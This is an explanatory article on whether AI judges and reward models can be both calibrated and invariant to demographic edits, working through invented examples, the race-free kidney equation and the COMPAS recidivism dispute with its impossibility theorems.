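# Can an AI evaluator be both calibrated and demographically invariant?

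## AI judges, probability forecasts and demographic edits

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score text. The text may be another model's answer, a piece of reasoning, or a description of somebody's case. The user writes instructions on what to look for, adds the text, and gets back a score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that puts a question and a candidate answer into a prompt template and returns a number between 1 and 10.

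Companies use AI judges largely because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) report in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that human auditors in call centres typically review less than 5% of conversations. A judge can read every transcript, answer questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and write coaching notes. Its scores affect workers' pay and promotion. Recruiters have begun to score job candidates with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities and no prose. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) point out in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* that software acts on such models' answers with no person in between.

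A reward model is an evaluator whose scores are used to train another model. In the usual arrangement, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers fit the reward model to records of which answers people preferred, and it then gives any new answer a single score. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several generated answers as training examples. A call-centre judge that marks women down harms the women on those calls, but a reward model with the same bias can pass it to a chatbot that many more people use. Xu and colleagues warn that judges' biases spread silently in this way.

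### What a score can stand for

A score may stand for a grade, a preference or a probability. The numbers can look alike, but they make different claims.

Grades are the most familiar type of AI judge output. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In one from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100. A grade of 70 out of 100 means that the answer is fairly good by some standard, not that something will happen 70% of the time.

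A preference shows only which of two answers is better. Most reward models give each answer its own score, but these scores are also only comparative. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that the standard training objective depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt leaves the objective unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to that prompt.

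A probability can be checked against what happens. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gives the example of someone who pastes an applicant's CV into a model and asks how likely the applicant is to do well in the job. Some applicants with identical CVs will do well and others will not, so the best available answer is the proportion who do well.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked a model questions such as whether a firm should make somebody a job offer, and recorded the probability it gave to the word "yes". That probability measures how strongly the model leans towards making the offer and is not a forecast about the applicant. A score can also put cases in the right order while being wrong as a probability. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues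 (2026) had Jev state the probability that a text was an attempt to hijack an AI system. On a small test set of 116 texts, an attack outscored a harmless text in about 98% of possible pairings, but the probabilities were too low, with half of the attacks receiving less than 50%.

### Base rates and two kinds of calibration

The base rate of an outcome in a group is the share of the group for whom it occurs. Calibration requires stated probabilities to match such real frequencies, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. To illustrate the difference, suppose ten trainees sit the same exam, five from a day class and five from an evening class, and two judges have forecast each trainee's chance of passing.

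| Trainee | Class | Passed? | Judge A's forecast | Judge B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Day | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | Day | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | Day | No | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | Day | No | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | Evening | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | Evening | No | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | Evening | No | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | Evening | No | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | Evening | No | 40% | 20% |

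The base rate of passing is 60% in the day class, 20% in the evening class and 40% among all ten.

A judge has overall calibration if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability *p*, the outcome occurs in a share *p*. Write *Y* = 1 when the outcome occurs and *S* for the stated probability, and the condition is

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* that the judge uses.

Judge A meets it. It said 40% ten times, and four of the ten passed.

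Calibration within groups is the same condition, holding separately in each group *g*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *p*, *G* = *g*) = *p*, for every *p* and every *g*.

Judge A fails here because it forecast 40% for both classes, while 60% of the day class and 20% of the evening class passed. Its forecasts were 20 points too low for the day class and 20 points too high for the evening class, and the errors cancel in the total. Judge B is calibrated within each class, so it is also calibrated overall, because groups that each match the stated probability still match it when pooled. Judge A shows that overall calibration does not guarantee calibration within each group. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a practical example, an evaluation of security decisions in which good aggregate calibration hid failures concentrated in particular groups of attacks.

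Neither condition requires much insight into individuals. Judge A could have produced its forecasts by repeating the base rate for all ten trainees, without reading anything about them. A judge that had looked at their homework might have told trainee 3 from trainee 4, and it would have been more useful but no better calibrated than Judge B.

Ten cases are too few for a reliable check. Forecasts on real data also rarely repeat exactly, so researchers group similar ones. Deußer and colleagues sort them into 15 bins of equal width, compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the outcome occurred there, and average the gaps.

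### The demographic edit

Calibration compares a judge with the world. A common fairness test compares the judge with itself. A demographic edit changes only the words that tell a person's group and leaves the rest of the text as it was. The evaluator has edit invariance if its score is the same before and after the edit. In the notation of Demir and colleagues, a template *T* combines the content of a case, *C*, with a group, *a*. If *s* is the evaluator's score, invariance requires

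*s*(*T*(*C*, *a*)) = *s*(*T*(*C*, *a′*))

for any two groups *a* and *a′*. Where a judge's score varies from run to run, the comparison is between average scores. No outcome appears anywhere in the formula, so a tester can apply it without knowing what became of anyone, or even to people who do not exist.

The test comes from audit studies in labour economics, in which researchers present employers with two applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's race. Any difference in treatment then points to that trait as the cause. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on two such studies, Pager (2003) and Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Tamkin and colleagues place their work in a tradition of audits going back to 1970.

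Language models make this sort of audit very easy. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote templates for 70 decisions, including parole, with blanks for age, race and gender. Filling the blanks with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders produced 9,450 prompts. They also ran a version that indicated race and gender through the person's name, which is closer to what a real file contains but is a less certain signal.

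Medical studies use much the same test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment that gives models cases of patients in pain, varying the patient's race among four options and sex between two while holding every other token (a word or piece of a word) fixed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models rank emergency patients by urgency, swaps the patient's sex and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs and medication the same. It leaves out pregnancy and complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate and cervix because the swapped patient would make no clinical sense, so people who run the test first have to decide which cases it applies to.

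### The rearrest example

An AI judge grading a proof clearly makes a mistake if it changes the grade when only the student's name changes, say from Maria to Mark. In the grading task of *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a single student's solution against a reference answer, based on whether the logic holds, which steps are missing and how much partial credit the work has earned. The judge can assess all of this from the written work. Even if the girls in the class had better marks than the boys on average, that would be no reason to read the proof differently.

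Suppose a chatbot tells a 19-year-old US citizen that the law on registering for the military draft applies to them, and a judge has to mark the reply as right or wrong. The Selective Service System's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the statute authorises the registration of "male persons" only, so the reply is right if the citizen is a man and wrong if the citizen is a woman. (The United States planned to make registration automatic in December 2026, but still only for men under 26, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026).) A judge that is invariant to edits of the citizen's sex would have to give the same mark in both cases, even though the reply is true in one and false in the other.

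Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use the military draft as an example of a case where a model should distinguish between groups. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 assumed that groups should be treated the same. A model that never distinguished men from women could do very well on most of these benchmarks and still answer questions about the draft incorrectly. To separate the two kinds of case, Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires.

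Forecasts about people are harder to sort. Take this prompt:

> The person is a man. The person has two convictions for theft and one for drug possession. What is the probability that police will rearrest this person within two years?

The demographic edit replaces "man" with "woman" and changes nothing else. Suppose that, among people with this record, police rearrest 30% of the men and 10% of the women within two years, and that equally many men and women have such a record. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic, but a gap in this direction is realistic. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a lender's risk scores, mentions that criminal risk assessments tend to overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. One would expect this from a score that ignores sex if women with a given record reoffend less often than men with the same record. The question is about rearrest,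 which depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does, so the two rates don't directly measure crime.

Sex is relevant here, unlike in the proof example, because the record leaves much uncertain and knowing whether the person is a man or a woman changes the probability of arrest. It doesn't settle the answer, though, as it does in the draft example, because most of the men and most of the women are not arrested. A judge with edit invariance must give the man and the woman the same number, so it cannot give 30% for him and 10% for her. However, Judge A also gave everyone the same number, and its forecast was right for the ten trainees as a whole. This leaves open whether a judge that passes the edit test must state wrong probabilities.

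## When ignoring a person's group makes a forecast miscalibrated

A judge that passes the edit test can still be calibrated overall. Whether it can also be calibrated within each group depends mainly on whether the group helps predict the outcome once the rest of the text is known.

Write *A* for the person's group, *X* for everything else in the text and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the police rearrest the person. The best forecast from the whole text is

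*q*(*X*, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*),

the share of people with that text and that group for whom the outcome occurs. A demographic edit changes *A* and leaves *X* alone, so the best forecast stays the same under every edit only if this share is equal across groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*).

When the equation holds, *X* screens off *A*, meaning that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the other facts in the case are known. The best forecast is edit-invariant exactly when *X* screens off *A*. In the earlier grading example, the written proof screens off the student's name.

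Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that developers can safely drop a trait that adds no predictive value. They also note the odd consequence that, if race and sex add nothing to the other facts, developers with enough records of white men could use those records alone to build a model that is accurate for everybody.

In the rearrest example, the record does not screen off sex, since the rates are 30% for men and 10% for women.

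### The blind forecast

A blind forecast, meaning one with edit invariance, can depend only on *X*. The most accurate blind forecast is P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), which is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the people with that text. In the example, equal numbers of men and women have the record, so the best blind forecast is 20%.

This forecast is calibrated overall, since police rearrest 20% of the people who receive it, but it is 10 points too high for the women and 10 points too low for the men. The errors are equal only because the groups are the same size. If nine in ten people with this record were men, the best blind forecast would be 28%, which is 2 points too low for the men and 18 points too high for the women.

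### What ignoring the group costs

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Log loss, another common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

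| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected Brier score, stating each group's own rate | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Expected Brier score, stating 20% for everyone | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Expected log loss in bits, stating each group's own rate | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.675 |
| Expected log loss in bits, stating 20% for everyone | 0.922 | 0.522 | 0.722 |

Ignoring sex therefore costs 0.01 in expected Brier score and about 0.047 bits in log loss.

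The Brier figure has a simple origin. If somebody's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². Even a perfect forecaster pays the first term, because the outcome is uncertain. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and here it is 0.1² = 0.01 for both sexes. Averaged over all texts, the cost of using the best blind forecast is

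E[Var(*q*(*X*, *A*) | *X*)],

the expected variance of the best forecast among people with the same text. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give this formula for squared error. With two groups that make up shares *w* and 1 − *w* of the people with some text, the variance for that text is *w*(1 − *w*) times the squared difference between their rates.

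Ignoring the group raises expected log loss by I(*Y*; *A* | *X*), the conditional mutual information of outcome and group given the text. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the group after reading the rest of the text. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) looked for loss functions that give a sensible value to extra information. They required that this value never rise when outcomes are merged without losing anything relevant to the information. For outcomes with three or more possible values, only log loss meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. For yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest, other measures also meet it, including the increase in Brier loss. The increases in log loss and Brier loss are both zero when *Y* is independent of *A* given *X*, and positive otherwise.

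In a ranking of judges by Brier score, 0.16 and 0.15 would look almost the same, even though the judge who scored 0.16 estimates every woman's risk at twice its true value.

Diabetes forecasts show the same pattern in real data. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults to estimate each person's risk from age and body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Among all people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among Asian Americans with that estimate, about 2% did. Among white people with an estimated risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes. Adding ten more facts about each person, including waist size, income and family history of diabetes, did not remove these errors, so race still helped predict diabetes even when those facts were known.

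But the practical loss was small. Screening is generally worthwhile when the risk of diabetes is above about 1.5%. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian patients, and at least 93% of patients in each other group, would get the same advice whether or not the model used race. The rest were close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of a test are about equal. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a hypothetical patient in this position, whose estimated risk is 1.9% when the model ignores race. Only 1.3% of patients like this one have diabetes, so with the more accurate figure the patient would avoid a test.

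### A proof for paired tests

In a paired test, every text appears once with each group label, as in the templates that Tamkin and colleagues filled in. On such a test, an edit-invariant judge can be calibrated within both groups only if the groups have equal base rates.

The first step comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a judge is calibrated among women and gives 50 of them a forecast of 20%. Then police rearrest 10 of the 50, and the 50 forecasts also add up to 10. The same match holds at every other forecast the judge uses. Adding up over all the women and dividing by their number gives a mean forecast equal to the women's base rate. For any group *a* and score *S*, calibration within the group implies

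E[*S* | *A* = *a*] = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*).

Judge B in the exam example met this condition in both classes.

Second, each text appears with both labels and the judge's score does not depend on the label, so the men's scores and the women's scores are the same list of numbers and have the same mean. Calibration within groups requires each group's mean score to equal its base rate, which is impossible if the base rates differ.

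The argument does not depend on how the judge arrives at its scores, so it applies to more capable models too. Kleinberg and colleagues use its first step to prove a theorem about error rates, and they remark that this step also rules out equal average scores for groups with unequal base rates. If the base rates in a paired test are equal, the judge can always meet both conditions by forecasting the shared base rate for everybody.

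### When both conditions can hold

The proof uses the base rates of the paired test, where the men and the women have the same records. In the population, men's and women's records may differ, and a difference in base rates there need not cause any conflict.

Suppose police rearrest 40% of people with a long record and 10% of people with a short one, whether they are men or women. Three-quarters of the men have a long record, but only a quarter of the women do, so the base rate of rearrest is 32.5% for men and 17.5% for women. An evaluator that gives 40% for every long record and 10% for every short one is calibrated within both groups, and its scores don't change when a tester changes the sex listed in a case. It can ignore sex despite the different base rates because sex adds no information about rearrest once the record is known.

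*X* also screens off *A* when the rest of the text reveals the group. If a file mentions prostate treatment, the word "man" adds nothing. A judge can infer the person's sex from the treatment and still have edit invariance, because the edit leaves that detail in place. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the group adds nothing to a person's recorded features. They explain that this loses no generality, because the features can include the group itself. A judge with edit invariance can't use the group as a feature when the label is the only clue to it.

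Screening off is sufficient for a calibrated, edit-invariant forecast, but it isn't necessary, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose the day class follows a blue textbook and the evening class a red one. In each class, half the trainees study from the blue book and half from the red. Trainees who study from the book their class follows pass 80% of the time, and the others pass 20%.

| Book the trainee studied | Pass rate, day class | Pass rate, evening class |
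|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80% | 20% |
| Red | 20% | 80% |
| Both books together | 50% | 50% |

A judge that states 50% for everyone has edit invariance. It is also calibrated within both classes, as half of each class passes. The book doesn't screen off the class, however, and a judge that used both facts could state 80% or 20%. Ignoring the class costs 0.09 in expected Brier score, nine times as much as ignoring sex in the rearrest example, yet a check of calibration within each class would find nothing wrong. (Multicalibration, a stricter condition that covers smaller and overlapping groups, would expose the problem if day-class trainees with the blue book counted as a group.)

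Calibration within groups is a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining to show how someone could exploit this. A bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated within both groups, but the bank still refuses loans to creditworthy people in risky neighbourhoods.

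Errors can also cancel in a summary figure. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measure miscalibration at each score by subtracting one group's outcome rate from the other's among people with that score. The difference is 20 points in the rearrest example. They then add up the differences across scores, giving more weight to scores that many members of both groups receive. A positive difference at low scores can offset a negative one at high scores, so the total can be zero even for a judge that is wrong about both groups at every score. Elzayn and Goldin state that they do not mean such offsets are ethically acceptable. A tester can find the errors by checking each score separately or by adding the absolute differences.

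### Edited copies have no outcomes

A tester cannot check calibration directly on edited copies. If the tester changes "man" to "woman" in the description of a real man with three convictions, records can show whether police rearrested the man, but the woman is invented and has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

Giving each edited copy the outcome of its original would hide the miscalibration. Suppose a tester takes 100 real men and 100 real women with the record from the rearrest example, of whom 30 men and 10 women were rearrested. The tester copies each case, changing the gender and keeping the outcome. Each gender label now has 200 cases and 40 rearrests. The copying has made the base rate 20% under both labels, so the blind forecast of 20% appears calibrated within both groups.

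Edited texts are therefore enough to test invariance, but testing calibration within groups requires outcomes for real men and women. The right forecast for the edited copy is the rearrest rate among real women with the same record. If there are no such women, the tester cannot determine that forecast from the data.

### Accurate training tends towards calibration within groups

A model fitted to real outcomes is often close to calibrated within groups, even when its developers didn't aim for that. If its forecasts are consistently too high for women, lowering them would reduce its average error, so training that minimises error will tend to lower them if it can.

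Liu and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They compare a model with *q*, the best forecast from the text and the group together, and call the difference in expected loss the excess risk. Their calibration gap is the average distance between the stated probability and the actual frequency among people of the same group with the same forecast. They prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ),

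where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. A model whose excess risk is close to zero must therefore be close to calibrated within groups. The square root makes this less reassuring than it sounds, since a small excess risk can go with a large gap. In the rearrest example, the blind forecast has an excess risk of 0.01 and a calibration gap of 10 percentage points. The theorem only guarantees that the gap is at most 40.

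For squared error, the excess risk has three parts. The first comes from having too few training examples and the second from using too simple a kind of model, so developers can reduce these with more data and more flexible models. The third, given by the variance formula above, comes from not knowing the group, and more data on the same facts cannot reduce it. A judge with edit invariance trained on a million records like the one in the example could still give no better forecast than 20%.

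Leaving out a person's group sometimes makes little difference to calibration. Liu and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to a dataset of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With race and sex included, its scores were calibrated for both traits, within the margin of error. Without the group variable, the scores were only slightly less well calibrated. One likely reason is that other entries, such as being a husband or a wife, largely reveal a person's sex.

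The theorem's guarantee is weaker for small groups. Its bound is five times as wide for a group that makes up 1% of the cases as for one that makes up 25%. The guarantee also applies only to models that are accurate about the outcome in question. Most developers of AI judges have not trained them on rearrest records, so the theorem offers little assurance about their rearrest forecasts. Demir and colleagues propose training objectives that reward similar behaviour after a demographic edit. Such an objective would work against accuracy in forecasts where the group is informative.

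### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood per minute. Measuring it directly is complicated and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Earlier studies found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A widely used 2009 equation, which also adjusted for age and sex, therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. Changing "white" to "Black" on a patient's file raised the estimate by about 16%.

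In 2021 a working group of two US kidney organisations recommended a new version of the equation, which its developers had refitted without race. Critics of the old equation had argued that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that using it could contribute to racism in medicine. A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have since moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that US health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

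The new equation has edit invariance for race. It estimates kidney function, which is a quantity rather than a probability, so the counterpart to calibration within groups is that the estimates should match the measured values on average in each group. The developers checked this on 4,050 people with direct measurements, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

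| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Cystatin C in place of creatinine, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

The refitted equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups, as the blind forecast of rearrest does. When the developers varied the share of Black people in the fitting data, error shifted from one group to the other, but the difference between the groups' errors stayed the same. Deleting the multiplier without refitting, as some hospitals had done, applied everyone else's equation to Black patients and roughly doubled their error compared with refitting.

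The 2009 equation was also imperfectly calibrated, since it matched both groups in the data used to build it but overestimated Black participants' kidney function in the new data. Removing race turned this overestimate into an underestimate, with a median error of almost the same size. For other participants, the median error grew from 0.5 to 3.9. The direction of the error matters to patients because a low estimate can bring earlier treatment but can also lead to a mistaken diagnosis or rule out a useful drug. The developers calculated that the switch would raise the estimated share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lower the share among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%.

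The size of the errors varies a lot between populations. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of 12 studies, found that creatinine equations gave estimates for Black participants that ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*, a study of UK patients, found that the 2021 equation's estimates were 7.6 too low for Black people and 7.5 too high for South Asian people. The old equation had no separate adjustment for South Asian patients, so restoring its multiplier would not correct their estimates. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study, removing the adjustment for Black patients from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for them.

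Doctors can avoid much of the conflict by measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates how well the kidneys filter. Once a patient's cystatin C is known, race adds little information about kidney function. Across the studies that Yan and colleagues combined, equations that used cystatin C alone, without race, gave estimates that were on average 0.5 too high for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others. The English study likewise found no evidence that equations containing cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. Individual estimates are still rough. In the developers' data, the cystatin C equation came within 30% of the measured value for 84.6% of Black participants, about the same as the 85.1% for the 2009 equation with race.

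## The recidivism-score dispute and the impossibility theorems

The best-known conflict between calibration and fairness is about error rates. It emerged in 2016 from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people in the criminal justice system by their risk of reoffending. Two theorems that came out of the dispute show that a calibrated score usually cannot have equal error rates across groups. They don't show that a calibrated judge must also fail the edit test, because they are about error rates, not edits to a text. The dispute was about race, but the COMPAS records also contain a case involving sex that bears on the edit test.

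### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software from the company Northpointe that turns answers to a questionnaire into risk scores from 1 (lowest) to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered the questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

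ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how journalists at the US news organisation tested these scores. They obtained the records of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings. The journalists believed they had two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

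| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. Black defendants had nearly twice the false positive rate of white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

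Northpointe replied that this was the wrong measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the company looked instead at precision, which was similar for both groups. Precision here is the share of people with a medium or high score whom police rearrested.

Both sides were counting the same false alarms, 805 black defendants and 349 white ones, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica divided by those in each group who had no new arrest, which gives 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe's measure divides by those in each group who had a medium or high score, which gives 37% and 41%, so such a score was slightly more likely to be a false alarm if the defendant was white.

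Other critics of ProPublica argued that the right test was calibration. Because COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, researchers check whether people with the same score have the same rearrest rate regardless of race. If they do, replacing each score with its rearrest rate gives probabilities that are calibrated within each group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly passes this test for black and white defendants. The remaining differences don't support ProPublica's case, since its own analysis found that black defendants had higher rearrest rates than white defendants in every risk category.

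The imbalance grew when ProPublica excluded medium scores, which some critics thought it should not have counted. With only high scores counted, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false alarm. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the imbalance. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

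### An error in the data

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had built its two-year sample incorrectly. The arrest records ended at about 1 April 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. As a result, the sample included 998 people scored after 1 April 2014, all of them recidivists. Without them, the sample has 6,216 people and the overall rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

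| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. A false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect them. False negative rates hardly change, because the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other recidivists. Northpointe's defence is a little weaker, because the gap in precision grows from about four points to about six. Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply and also missed the mistake.

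The correction matters more to anyone who wants to turn COMPAS scores into probabilities, because the original data overstate the rearrest rate at every score. Researchers have used the original data in many studies of fairness.

### The theorem about average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether any score could satisfy both ProPublica and its critics. They required calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores with many possible values. Among people with no new arrest, the average score must be the same in each group, and the same must hold among people with a new arrest. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome correctly.

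The proof is short. Let *m* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members with no new arrest, and *y* the average score of its members with a new arrest. Calibration within groups makes the group's average score equal to *m*, which was also the first step of the paired-test proof. That average combines *x* and *y* in proportion to the number of people behind each, so

(1 − *m*)*x* + *my* = *m*.

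Rearranging gives

*x* = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] × (1 − *y*).

On a graph of *y* against *x*, this is a straight line for each base rate. Lines for different base rates have different slopes and cross only where *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only at that point. There, everybody with a new arrest had a score of 100% and everybody else had a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

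If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and people with a new arrest have an average score of 70% in both groups, then by the equation people with no new arrest must average 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. Judge B in the exam example had the same problem. It was calibrated within each class, but among trainees who failed, it gave 60% to those in the day class and only 20% to those in the evening class.

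When the base rates are equal, predicting that shared rate for everyone meets all three conditions, but it does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so allowing small deviations does not remove the conflict. Like the paired-test proof, the theorem holds however the scores are produced, including by human forecasters.

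### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. In a group with base rate *m*, a tool correctly flags a share *m*(1 − FNR) of all members, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags a share (1 − *m*)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the precision (its technical name is positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Putting these together gives

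FPR = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The next table shows this for a tool with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
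| Correct flags | 300 | 240 |
| All flags | 500 | 400 |
| False alarms | 200 | 160 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The identity also shows roughly how much of the Broward imbalance follows from the base rates. If the tool had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the white false positive rate in ProPublica's original data would have been about 27%. The actual rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants, so by this estimate the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

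A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculated that doing so while holding precision at 59% for both groups would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants whom police went on to rearrest. The alternative is to let precision differ, for example by using a separate cutoff for each group, which she suggests may sometimes be the better choice.

False positive rates matter because false alarms harm people. If a medium or high score added a year to a defendant's sentence, then by Chouldechova's formula black defendants who were not rearrested would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who were not rearrested. The theorems do not settle whether this difference makes a calibrated score unfair, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one condition over another.

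### What the theorems mean for the edit test

Neither theorem involves demographic edits. In the model used by Kleinberg and colleagues, the scoring rule takes a person's features as input but not a separate group label, so changing the label alone doesn't change the score. Because the features can also include the group, the theorem holds whether or not a score uses group membership, so it can't be a reason for or against edit invariance.

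In the earlier example of long and short records, the evaluator was calibrated within both groups, but three-quarters of the men and only a quarter of the women had long records and so received the higher score of 40%. If a court flags everyone with that score, it flags 67% of the men and 18% of the women who have no new arrest. The error rates differ this much even though changing the sex in any file leaves the score unchanged.

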